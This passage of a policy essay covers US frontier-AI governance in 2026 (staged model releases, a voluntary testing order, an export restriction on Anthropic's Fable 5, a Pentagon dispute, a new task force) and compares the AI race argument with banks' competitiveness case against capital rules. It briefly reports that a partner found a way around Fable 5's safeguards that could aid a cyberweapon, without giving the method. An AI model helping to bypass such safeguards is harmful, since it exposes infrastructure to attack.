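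This reply is a good argument about cyberattacks, but it depends on defenders getting the model before attackers do. If a developer releases a model to everyone on the same day, the lead gives defenders no extra time. The reply therefore supports releasing dangerous models in stages, which a government might have to require if some developers refused. It is weaker on the other dangers, because a lead makes a model more attractive to thieves and doesn't fix faults in a country's own weapons.

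### Mythos and the order Trump dropped

In April 2026, Anthropic tried a staged release through a program it called Project Glasswing. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected government and technology partners, including companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities.

Mythos changed the debate inside the administration. The Commerce Department had already signed agreements with frontier developers for CAISI to test their models before release. After Mythos, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent played a large part in AI policy. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes him as reportedly one of a group of officials who took the risks seriously. Some officials compared the oversight they were planning to an "FDA for AI". Steve Bannon and more than 60 other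 figures from Trump's own movement urged the president to make testing mandatory.

The White House drafted a much milder order and invited the heads of AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21. About three hours before the ceremony, it cancelled the event. Trump told reporters, "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had spoken to him since the previous evening. Sacks reportedly relayed a concern that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and hand China the lead.

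China may not have been the main reason. One of Axios' sources said that Trump "just hates regulation", and that Sacks hated the order too. Either way, the race argument had rarely been used against such a light measure. The draft let developers offer the government up to 90 days' access to a model, so a company that found this too slow could have offered less or none. Its opponents had to base their case on what later officials might do with the program.

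That worry was reasonable, because voluntary programs sometimes become compulsory and 90 days is nearly the whole lead that Raschka measured. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, accepted that a participating company would ship later than one that stayed out. They also questioned whether CAISI had enough staff, citing a remark by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute that companies had recently released six models in three months.

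### What Trump signed on June 2

Twelve days later, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, compared the two texts and found that the period of government access had fallen from 90 days to 30. The full text, Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the voluntary framework works:

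1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The partners receive the model only after the 30 days, so the public could wait longer than that. Even so, this is a sensible way to use a lead, because it gives defenders a head start and does not by itself stop a developer from training the next model.

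The order also provides that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The May draft already had this clause, so the objectors did not win it by getting the signing postponed. The order differs from the draft by 60 days of optional access.

Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, thought it did almost nothing to protect Americans. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubted that the framework was really voluntary, and warned that open-ended orders like this one give officials more ways to control how companies develop and use AI. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) likewise called the order voluntary in form, but pointed to the institutions it created and the classified tests it set up at the NSA.

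### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring foreign nationals from accessing either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

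The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's license requirement for one company as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Ten days earlier, a clause in Trump's order had ruled out using the order to create a licensing system. But that clause limited only the order's section on frontier models, and Commerce imposed its requirement under a different law.

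The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. These letters take effect immediately and require no public rulemaking. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

It is doubtful that the law covered this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by listed countries, including China and Russia. But it restricted every foreign national and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

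Under either provision, Commerce had to treat access to a model as an export. Export rules cover the release of technology to a foreigner even inside the United States, but someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives its answers, not its weights. The department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

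Commerce could argue that giving users access to a model amounts to releasing it, because they can copy its abilities through distillation. The essay argues that this is a stretch, because the department's rules do not count potential access to a technology as releasing it. Rozenshtein (2026), however, considered Commerce's authority at least plausible in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He reasoned that weights are clearly technology, and that some of a model's answers might count too if they contained information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign access unless Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate.

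Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the weakness as narrow and warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

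Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban kept little from attackers, who could have used a Chinese model instead. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but it also reported that CAISI had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

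On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. The public had no access for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed when announcing the decision that exports of the models no longer needed a license, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

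By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research.

The restriction may therefore have improved security a little, but it also hurt security by taking Mythos 5 away for two weeks from the partners who were using it for defense. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign employees could also keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, if it lasted, would make it hard for American developers to recruit abroad.

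After seeing Anthropic lose its best product overnight, other developers would have found it hard to decline even a voluntary government request. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic over limits the company had set itself. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude, its AI model, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the company refused to remove these restrictions, Trump ordered federal agencies on February 27, 2026, to stop using its technology, according to PPC Land (2026). The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using its products.

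The government had made two designations under different laws, so two sets of court rulings followed. In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government from blacklisting Anthropic. In August, a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reported that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

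The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The military has good reason to worry about this, because it cannot plan an operation around software that a supplier might restrict halfway through. Many people would also rather have elected officials than a company decide how the armed forces fight. But any developer that trains and updates its own models can influence them, and the government depended on that same ability in June, when it wanted Anthropic to strengthen Fable 5's safeguards.

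A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy from someone else, but the designation also cut Anthropic off from the Pentagon's partners. The designation is hard to justify with the race argument, since it kept one of the country's best models away from the people who would need it in a war with China. Hegseth nevertheless celebrated the June export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

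When a government does not regulate developers, the limits they set for themselves matter more. The designation gave every company that sells to the Pentagon a reason to set fewer limits. This should trouble anyone who favors leaving developers alone because responsible companies can police themselves, whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, six companies signed their accord with Trump, and the White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance promoted working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force that coordinates the federal government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,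 chairs it.

Trump did not explain what powers the SI Force would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. A president can ask a task force to advise him and coordinate agencies, but he cannot give it any authority over private companies beyond what Congress has granted. To compel a developer to do something, the SI Force would need an agency to use an existing law, as Commerce did in June.

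The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The race argument treats largely the same risks as less urgent than keeping the US lead, and the administration requested the study after nearly two years of policy based on that judgment.

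Hashim and colleagues reported that in early December the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The six companies that signed the accord agreed to the date. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company will also form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

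All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Illinois's law, by contrast, requires independent audits. The SI Force's deadlines will probably still influence the companies, which know from Anthropic's experience what else the government can do. But a company that complies because it fears an unrelated penalty has no written standard to meet, so it cannot easily tell when it has done enough.

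The government's own testers have become harder to observe. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This raised concerns about the center's independence.

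### Who loses from case-by-case control

By late 2026 the federal government still had no binding safety rules for frontier developers, but it was not leaving them alone. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, and Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

| Action | Legal basis | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
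|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain designations, early 2026 | Two separate federal laws | Anthropic barred from work for the Pentagon and its partners | One found unconstitutional, one upheld |
| Order on frontier models, June 2 | Presidential order that creates no duty for developers | May offer up to 30 days' access | Voluntary |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 letter, June 12 | Export control law, disputed | Anthropic needed a license for any foreign user | Withdrawn June 30 |
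| SI Force deadlines, December | None that binds the companies | Promise to hire auditors and set internal standards | First deadline December 31 |

Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned about this in May, 17 days before the Fable 5 letter. They argued that scrapping the draft order would not keep the government out of AI, and would leave what Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative. They predicted that in an emergency the country would have only whatever the White House could put together in a hurry.

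Discretion has advantages, because officials can act within hours and on secret intelligence, and no legislature can foresee every weakness in a model. The Fable 5 restriction was also much shorter than the longest suspension the FRONTIER bill would allow. But the bill would require written findings before a suspension, whereas the letter Anthropic received gave no details of the government's concern.

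Private directives hurt the public most directly, because people cannot judge a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* makes this point and notes that Commerce did not explain why it had singled out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. That made it difficult to tell whether the directive was a security measure or a punishment, even if officials were acting in good faith.

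Developers can't plan when the government controls models case by case. Anthropic has asked that the government's power to block unsafe models be written into law, with a transparent process and equal treatment for every frontier developer. Under case-by-case control, a company's treatment depends partly on whether its leader can telephone the president and whether it has quarreled with the Pentagon. A start-up is unlikely to have such access. Sacks and others opposed the draft order because they feared a licensing system, but a published licensing system would at least have given companies a standard to meet and a decision to appeal.

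The US lead could suffer as well. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that see Washington cut off access to top models have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive suppliers. A business in Germany or India that depended on Fable 5 lost it overnight because of a letter it could not read. Neither Washington nor Beijing could have switched off a Chinese open-weight model running on the business's own computers.

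## What is banking's competitiveness case against capital rules, and what is its record?

Banks have argued since at least the early 1980s that stricter capital rules at home help foreign rivals. Governments have sometimes accepted this competitiveness case as a reason for lighter rules at home, and at other times have used it to demand stricter rules abroad.

### What capital does

Suppose a bank has made loans worth 100. Its owners might have supplied 4 and its depositors and other lenders 96, or the owners 8 and the lenders 92. Some borrowers then default, and the bank loses 5.

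| | Owners supplied 4 | Owners supplied 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the loans after the loss | 95 | 95 |
| Debt to depositors and other lenders | 96 | 92 |
| Owners' loss | 4 | 5 |
| Remaining capital | 0 | 3 |
| Loss to lenders or the government | 1 | 0 |

The bank with 4 of capital can no longer repay everyone. Depositors who suspect this have a reason to withdraw their money before others do. The bank may then have to sell loans quickly, which lowers the value of similar loans at other banks. To stop the trouble from spreading, governments often cover the missing 1. The bank with 8 of capital has also lost a lot of money, but it can still repay its depositors in full.

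*Fallacies, Irrelevant Facts, and Myths in the Discussion of Capital Regulation* (Admati, DeMarzo and colleagues, 2010) explains that capital is a way of funding a bank and that no money sits idle because of it. Both banks in the example have lent out the full 100. People often wrongly describe capital as money that a bank must "set aside", as if it were cash in a vault.

Regulators usually set the capital requirement as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer loans count for less. The first international standard, from 1988, required 8%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to companies. Home loans counted at half their value, so $100 of them required $4. Loans to the governments of rich countries required no capital.

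### Whose cost is it?

Suppose a bank has loans of 100 that earn 4.5 a year, and it pays 4% on its debts. With 4 of capital, it pays 3.84 in interest and makes a profit of 0.66, a return of 16.5% for its owners. With 8 of capital, it pays 3.68 and makes 0.82, but the return falls to 10.25%. If shareholders still insist on 16.5%, the bank has to earn 5 on its loans. Charging every borrower an extra half a percentage point would be a serious handicap against a foreign bank that didn't have to.

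Admati and colleagues reply that shareholders should not insist on the same return, because more capital makes their shares safer. If the loans earn only 3.5 in a bad year, shareholders lose 8.5% at the bank with 4 of capital and 2.25% at the bank with more. If the safer bank's shareholders accept a return of 10.25%, both banks have a total funding cost of 4.5, and the safer bank doesn't need to charge borrowers more.

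In practice, funding costs probably rise somewhat. Companies can deduct interest, but not dividends, from their taxable profits, so a bank that replaces 4 of debt with capital pays more tax, about 0.03 a year in the example at the US corporate rate of 21%. Lenders also accept low interest from a risky bank if they expect the government to rescue it and repay them. More capital makes a rescue less likely, which reduces this subsidy.

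The extra tax and the loss of taxpayer backing are costs to the bank but not to society. The Treasury receives the tax, and taxpayers no longer bear a risk that nobody paid them to take. In *The parade of the bankers*, Admati and Hellwig (2024) propose that owners supply 30% of a large bank's funding. They stop short of 100% because deposits are useful to the people who hold them.

The economist Douglas Elliott objected that selling new shares can be difficult or impossible for banks. Admati and Hellwig answer that a profitable bank can build capital by keeping its earnings. This is a good answer if the bank has several years to comply, but one that has to raise its ratio quickly may cut lending instead, which is why Admati and colleagues want regulators to forbid dividends during the transition. Admati and Hellwig also say they know of no model that properly estimates the costs and benefits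 of different levels of capital. They are confident that capital of 3% of total assets is unsafe, but they don't show that 30% is better than, say, 20%.

Even if the cost of capital rules is private, as Admati and Hellwig argue, bankers could be right that the rules move lending abroad. A rival whose government still subsidizes its debts can undercut a bank that has lost the subsidy. Admati and Hellwig reply that a country has no special interest in its own banks winning, because it can import financial services as it imports other things. That seems right in normal times, but a foreign bank may leave when it gets into trouble at home.

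### Japanese banks and the first Basel accord

In 1982 several Latin American governments could not repay their loans, and some of the largest American banks came close to failing. Congress had to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to those governments. Many members saw this as a bailout of the banks and wanted stricter capital rules in return. *Banking on the public* (Blom 2011) reports that Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that extra capital charges would weaken American banks against foreign competitors. Bankers, who faced tough competition from Japanese banks in particular, made the same case. The Cato Institute's *Dilemmas International Financial Regulation* recounts their argument that further regulation would widen an existing disparity.

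The banks then successfully challenged the regulators' authority to set capital levels under existing law, but this backfired by turning Congress toward strict rules. A 1983 law created a capital standard for all American banks and required the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement to meet the objection about foreign competition.

Volcker took the idea to the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, in March 1984. Blom quotes an insider's recollection that it was "greeted with a yawn". The Bank of England was more interested, and in January 1987 the US and UK agreed on a common measure of capital. The Bank's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987) justified the agreement on "both prudential and competitive grounds" and named Japan as a country the Bank hoped would follow. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart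 regulations to ease risks in global banking* reported that analysts expected the two governments to start lobbying the Japanese.

Japan's finance ministry did not think its banks needed more capital, but American officials held up licenses for several Japanese banks that wanted to enter the US market. Japan could hardly risk exclusion from New York and London, the two most important financial centers, so it negotiated over what counted as capital. Japanese banks owned large amounts of company shares that had risen in value, and Japanese rules let them count 70% of these unrealized gains. The three countries settled on 45%. The full accord, now known as Basel I, followed in July 1988, and countries had until 1992 to put it into effect. The BIS's *History of the Basel Committee* gives the accord's aims as strengthening the stability of international banking and removing a source of competitive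 inequality.

Here the competitiveness case led to stricter rules in more countries. American banks could not stop Congress from raising capital requirements, so they had reason to want their rivals held to the same rules. But the outcome depended on American and British control over access to markets that Japanese banks needed.

Basel I probably did little to make competition between international banks more equal. *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (Wagster, 1996) studied how the accord affected the wealth of bank shareholders. Cheap funding had helped Japanese banks capture more than a third of international lending, so an accord that removed this advantage should have lowered their share prices. Wagster found that their shareholders instead gained 31.63%, while shareholders of other countries' banks had no significant gain or loss. He concluded that Japanese banks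 had kept their advantage. It is hard to separate the effect of a long negotiation from other news during a stock market boom, but the result does not support the regulators' claim.

The fall in Japanese share prices after 1989 did much more damage to these banks. Suppose a bank had 100 of company loans, 4 of its owners' money and 9 of unrealized gains on shares. Because 45% of the gains counted as capital, they added about 4, and the bank just met the 8% requirement. If the gains then fell to 3, they added only 1.35, leaving the bank with 5.35 of capital. That could support only 67 of loans, so the bank had to find new capital or cut its lending by a third. Ito and Sasaki, in *Impacts of the Basle Capital Standard on Japanese Banks' Behavior*, found that between 1990 and 1993, banks with lower capital ratios tended to reduce lending and issue more subordinated debt, a kind of borrowing that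 counted toward the requirement.

In 1988, the world's ten largest banks were all Japanese. *Japanese Banking Problems* attributes their expansion to a high saving rate, successful exporters and the booming stock market, so lenient capital rules were at most part of the explanation. A decade later, the same banks were in trouble, and economists worried about the effect on US borrowers. Japan responded with more leniency. A 1998 law on revaluing land gave the banks extra capital on paper, which *Revisiting the Level Playing Field* (Allen and Chakraborty, 2007) describes as regulatory forbearance. Thinly capitalized rivals could take business from American banks, as American bankers had warned, but they could not keep it.

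### London and New York before 2008

Britain relied on the competitiveness case more openly in the years before the financial crisis. Its regulator, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), was required by law to consider the country's competitive position. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then finance minister, promised business leaders regulation with "not just a light touch but a limited touch". This mostly meant less intrusive supervision, with fewer inspections and more trust in banks' own managers.

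New York's leaders envied London. In January 2007 Mayor Michael Bloomberg and Senator Charles Schumer published a report by the consulting firm McKinsey. The report warned that New York could lose its position as the leading financial center. Much of it was about lawsuits, accounting rules and visas for skilled workers, but it also praised the FSA's approach and recommended protecting American competitiveness when the United States adopted Basel II, a revised accord that let large banks use their own models to estimate risk.

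In June 2007 the FSA gave the mortgage lender Northern Rock permission to use its own models under Basel II, which reduced the capital it needed. In July the bank announced a 30% increase in its dividend. In September depositors queued to withdraw their savings, and early the next year the government nationalized the bank. Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which had just led the takeover of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, needed £45.5 billion of public money. In its 2011 report on RBS's failure, the FSA estimated that the bank's best-quality capital at the end of 2007 had been about 2% of risk-weighted assets by later definitions. The FSA also blamed its own inadequate supervision, and mentioned sustained political pressure to regulate with a light touch and consider London's competitiveness.

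Admati and Hellwig point out that Irish and Icelandic banks did even better in international competition before both countries suffered severe banking crises. Irish law gave the central bank a duty to promote the country's financial industry. Rescuing the banks later cost Ireland about €64 billion. Iceland's three main banks grew to roughly ten times the size of its economy and collapsed within days of one another in October 2008. One of them, Landsbanki, had attracted British savers with high interest rates through a branch that Icelandic authorities supervised. The British government had to compensate those savers, so importing cheap financial services was riskier than it had seemed.

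Light rules were only part of the cause. They did not produce the bad American mortgages that set off the crisis, and Northern Rock's immediate problem was that it depended on short-term borrowing from financial markets. German banks also lost heavily, although Germany was not known for light-touch regulation. The international minimum was also low. Admati and Hellwig note that many important banks had equity below 2% of their total assets, because the Basel rules gave low weights to assets that were riskier than they looked. They also cite Andrew Haldane's finding that the banks that needed large bailouts had reported capital ratios at least as good as those of other banks. A British regulator who ignored competitiveness but enforced only the Basel minimum would therefore have prevented only some of the failures.

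Thin capital turned losses into bank failures. A bank with $2 of capital for every $100 of assets fails after losing $2, whatever the cause. The competitiveness case helped keep capital thin by making politicians and supervisors reluctant to require more than other countries did. New York's 2007 reports had much less influence because the crisis began before the government could act on most of their recommendations.

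### Dimon and the Basel III endgame

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised the minimum capital that banks must hold. Basel III, agreed in 2010, requires core capital of at least 7% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, including a buffer, and capital of at least 3% of its total assets. The committee then added a capital surcharge for the largest international banks. In September 2011 Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told the *Financial Times* that the rules were "blatantly anti-American" and that the United States should consider leaving the Basel agreement.

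JPMorgan made a profit of $19 billion that year and $58.5 billion in 2024, so the surcharge evidently did not ruin it. But higher interest rates, inflation and acquisitions all increased the later figure, and nobody knows what JPMorgan would have earned under lighter rules. Dimon's remark was also about the effect on America. In the IPS Journal's *Nonsense and bad rules persist in banking*, Admati recounts criticizing him for implying that whatever benefits large banks benefits the country.

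A second round of international talks ended in 2017 with limits on banks' use of their own risk models. American bankers call the last stage of this reform the Basel III endgame. In July 2023, a few months after Silicon Valley Bank and two other American banks failed, regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16%. The banks responded with an unusually public campaign. At a Senate hearing that December, their chief executives called themselves "strategic assets" of the United States, and Jane Fraser of Citigroup said several times that the proposal would harm American competitiveness abroad.

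Admati (2024) replied in a letter to the regulators that success in global competition is not a proper goal if it depends on taxpayer subsidies and exposes the public to harm. She joined about 30 academics in supporting the proposal, though she considered it too weak. She cited a study's estimate that American banks had $2.2 trillion in unrealized losses, and argued that much higher capital could have prevented the failures that spring.

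The banks largely won. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, outlined a version that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 9%, but regulators never formally proposed it. Regulators made a second full attempt on March 19, 2026, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). This package would lower requirements, and the Federal Reserve estimated that it would reduce core capital by $20 billion to $21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The Fed's board approved the proposals by six votes to one. Barr, who dissented, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise".

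Regulators were loosening other rules at the same time. In November 2025 they reduced the extra capital that the largest banks need relative to their total assets, a change that ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported would take effect by April 2026. In September 2026 the Fed voted to average its stress test results over two years and to ask for comments on the test scenarios every year, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The tests estimate each large bank's losses in a recession and help set its capital requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* calculated that recent final and proposed rules would together reduce required capital by 5.6% to 7.9%, depending on the type of bank. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Barr's former post, told Congress on December 1 that the board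 should adopt the endgame rules by the end of the month, according to Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*.

Besides making the competitiveness case, the banks warned that borrowers would pay more. A new administration had also appointed regulators who favored lighter rules. At the start of the March meeting, the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026) gives a different reason for changing the rules: almost two decades had passed since the crisis, and experience had shown that some of the rules adopted afterward might need adjusting. That could justify raising or lowering requirements, so it doesn't explain why they should fall overall.

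### Britain and Europe respond

In 2023 Britain gave its financial regulators an objective to support the economy's growth and international competitiveness, secondary to their main objectives, including the safety of banks. While Parliament was considering the change, a group of economists objected that favoring competitiveness over stability had already proved extremely costly in the financial crisis.

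The new objective soon affected policy. In January 2025 the Bank of England's regulatory arm postponed its version of the endgame rules to 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and uncertainty about America's own delayed plans. That December the Bank's Financial Policy Committee lowered its benchmark for capital across the banking system from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. Neither decision returned Britain to the standards of 2007.

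European banks make the same case. Oliver Wyman (2026), in a report prepared with the European Banking Federation, argues that successive layers of regulation have reduced banks' capacity to finance growth. The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the banking sector and the single market in banking* also finds the rules unduly complex. *The quickly fading memory of why and when bank capital is important* (Berg, Boivin and Geeroms, 2025) takes a different view of the European debate, as its title suggests.

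American banks complain that their rules are harsher than Europe's, while European banks complain that the Basel rules favor Americans. Both can be right about particular rules. For example, European banks tend to keep the home loans they make, while American banks sell most of theirs to investors, so a higher capital requirement for home loans affects European banks more. *Understanding the banking sector capital framework in the European Union* (Libertucci, Dzezulskis and McPhilemy, 2026) found that European requirements are, overall, broadly comparable to those elsewhere. If so, neither side has a large overall gap to close, though each can still find particular rules that are more lenient for the other.

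### Does business move to other banks?

The best evidence that higher capital requirements shift lending to foreign banks comes from Britain. Between 1998 and 2007, the Financial Services Authority (FSA) set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank it supervised and changed these minimums over time. It did not set them for branches of foreign banks, which their home regulators supervised. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used this difference to study the effect of raising requirements. Banks under the FSA's rules cut their lending, and foreign branches in Britain increased theirs, offsetting about a third of the reduction.

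This is very close to what the competitiveness case predicts, although two thirds of the lost lending did not move to the branches. The result also depends on a gap in the rules, which governments can partly close by setting the requirement according to where the borrower is. A foreign bank then needs the same capital as a domestic bank for the same loan. European countries already do this with the countercyclical buffer, an extra requirement that regulators can raise during a lending boom. The United States makes large foreign banks put their American subsidiaries under a holding company subject to US law.

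A second study, *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Gropp et al., 2019), shows that abruptly raising capital requirements can hurt borrowers. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of banks to reach a core capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. It chose the largest banks in each country until they covered half of the national banking sector, so a medium-sized bank could be included in one country while a similar bank elsewhere was not. The study compared such banks and found that those included improved their ratios mainly by reducing risk-weighted assets, including loans to companies and households, rather than by raising new capital. Companies that depended on these banks then invested less and grew more slowly.

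The European exercise gave banks less than a year to comply, during a sovereign debt crisis, when selling shares was unusually difficult. It is good evidence against sudden increases, but weaker evidence against a rule that banks can meet over several years from their profits. *Banking Regulation and Competitiveness of the EU Banking sector* (Kalinowski and Couppey-Soubeyran, 2026), a submission from a think tank that opposes weaker rules, also accepts that French data show short-term cuts in lending after requirements rise. It cites other research that finds the effect fades as banks adjust, mostly by retaining earnings.

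### Do better-capitalized banks fall behind?

Over longer periods, banks with more capital have tended to do at least as well as others. *Why Bank Capital Matters for Monetary Policy* (Gambacorta and Shin, 2018) covers 105 large banks in advanced economies from 1994 to 2012. A bank whose equity was higher by one percentage point of total assets paid about 0.04 percentage points less on its debt, and its lending grew about 0.6 percentage points faster a year. In the earlier example, raising capital from 4 to 5 would cost the bank 0.125 a year if shareholders kept demanding 16.5%. Cheaper debt would recover nearly a third of that, even before shareholders accepted a lower return.

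Berger and Bouwman examined American banks from 1984 to 2010 in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance during Financial Crises?* (2013). Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive and gain market share, both in crises and in normal times. For medium-sized and large banks, capital helped mainly during banking crises. This matters for the competitiveness case because a bank that loses a little business each year in good times may gain it back when its rivals fail. But well-run banks may both keep more capital and perform better, so neither study proves that forcing a badly run bank to raise capital would make it grow.

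Two studies examine how capital requirements themselves affect profitability. Behn and Reghezza, in *Capital requirements*, scored large euro-area banks on how efficiently they turned their resources into profit, and found that requirements had no statistically significant effect on the scores. Buchholz, Loeffler and Sigel, in *Do capital requirements and their international differences affect banks' profitability?*, studied large American and European banks from 2019 to 2024 and also found no sign that higher requirements reduced profits. But profit is an imperfect test of competitiveness, because a bank could protect its profits by giving up its least profitable business, which foreign banks might then take.

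Buchholz and colleagues did find that differences between countries mattered for one group. Large German banks with substantial business in the United States earned more when there was a gap between American and European requirements. Neither American banks operating in Europe nor other European banks with American business got this benefit. The researchers estimated that the German banks would become modestly more profitable if only Germany cut its requirements, but that the overall effect would be negative if the United States cut its requirements too.

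In 2009, after the financial crisis, the US government stress-tested the country's 19 largest banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. European authorities tested 91 banks in 2010 and found a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. The Irish banks in the test passed, and a few months later Ireland needed an international rescue. Over the following decade, American banks gained ground in global investment banking while Deutsche Bank, Royal Bank of Scotland and other European rivals retreated. Capital was not the only reason, since the American economy also recovered faster and Europe went through a debt crisis. But American banks were taking business from European banks in the same years that American bankers were complaining about having stricter rules than Europe's.

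## Does the AI argument mirror the banking one?

The race argument and the competitiveness argument in banking both conclude that a government should regulate its own companies lightly, because strict rules would help their foreign rivals. They also depend on similar premises. The banking argument works only if foreign competitors are close enough to take business, capital rules raise costs enough to matter, foreign governments do not impose the same rules, and the country gains more from its banks' market share than it loses from their fragility. The two arguments differ most on this last premise, because AI has military uses.

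| | Banking | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Named rival | Japanese banks in the 1980s, European banks later | Chinese developers |
| Claimed cost of rules | Dearer funding, so dearer loans | Later models |
| Claimed national stake | Lending to the economy, a leading financial center | Military and economic leadership |
| Who gains from lighter rules | Bank shareholders and managers, perhaps borrowers | Developers, their investors and suppliers, perhaps users |
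| Who bears the loss if it goes wrong | Shareholders first, then lenders, taxpayers and people who lose work in the recession | Shareholders first, then victims of an attack or accident that the developer cannot pay for |

### Private costs and foreign rules

Bank executives called their companies "strategic assets" of the United States when they opposed higher capital requirements in 2023. The AI Now Institute describes the same argument in AI, where arms-race logic makes any restraint on a company look unpatriotic. The institute responds that promoting national monopolies doesn't necessarily make a nation competitive.

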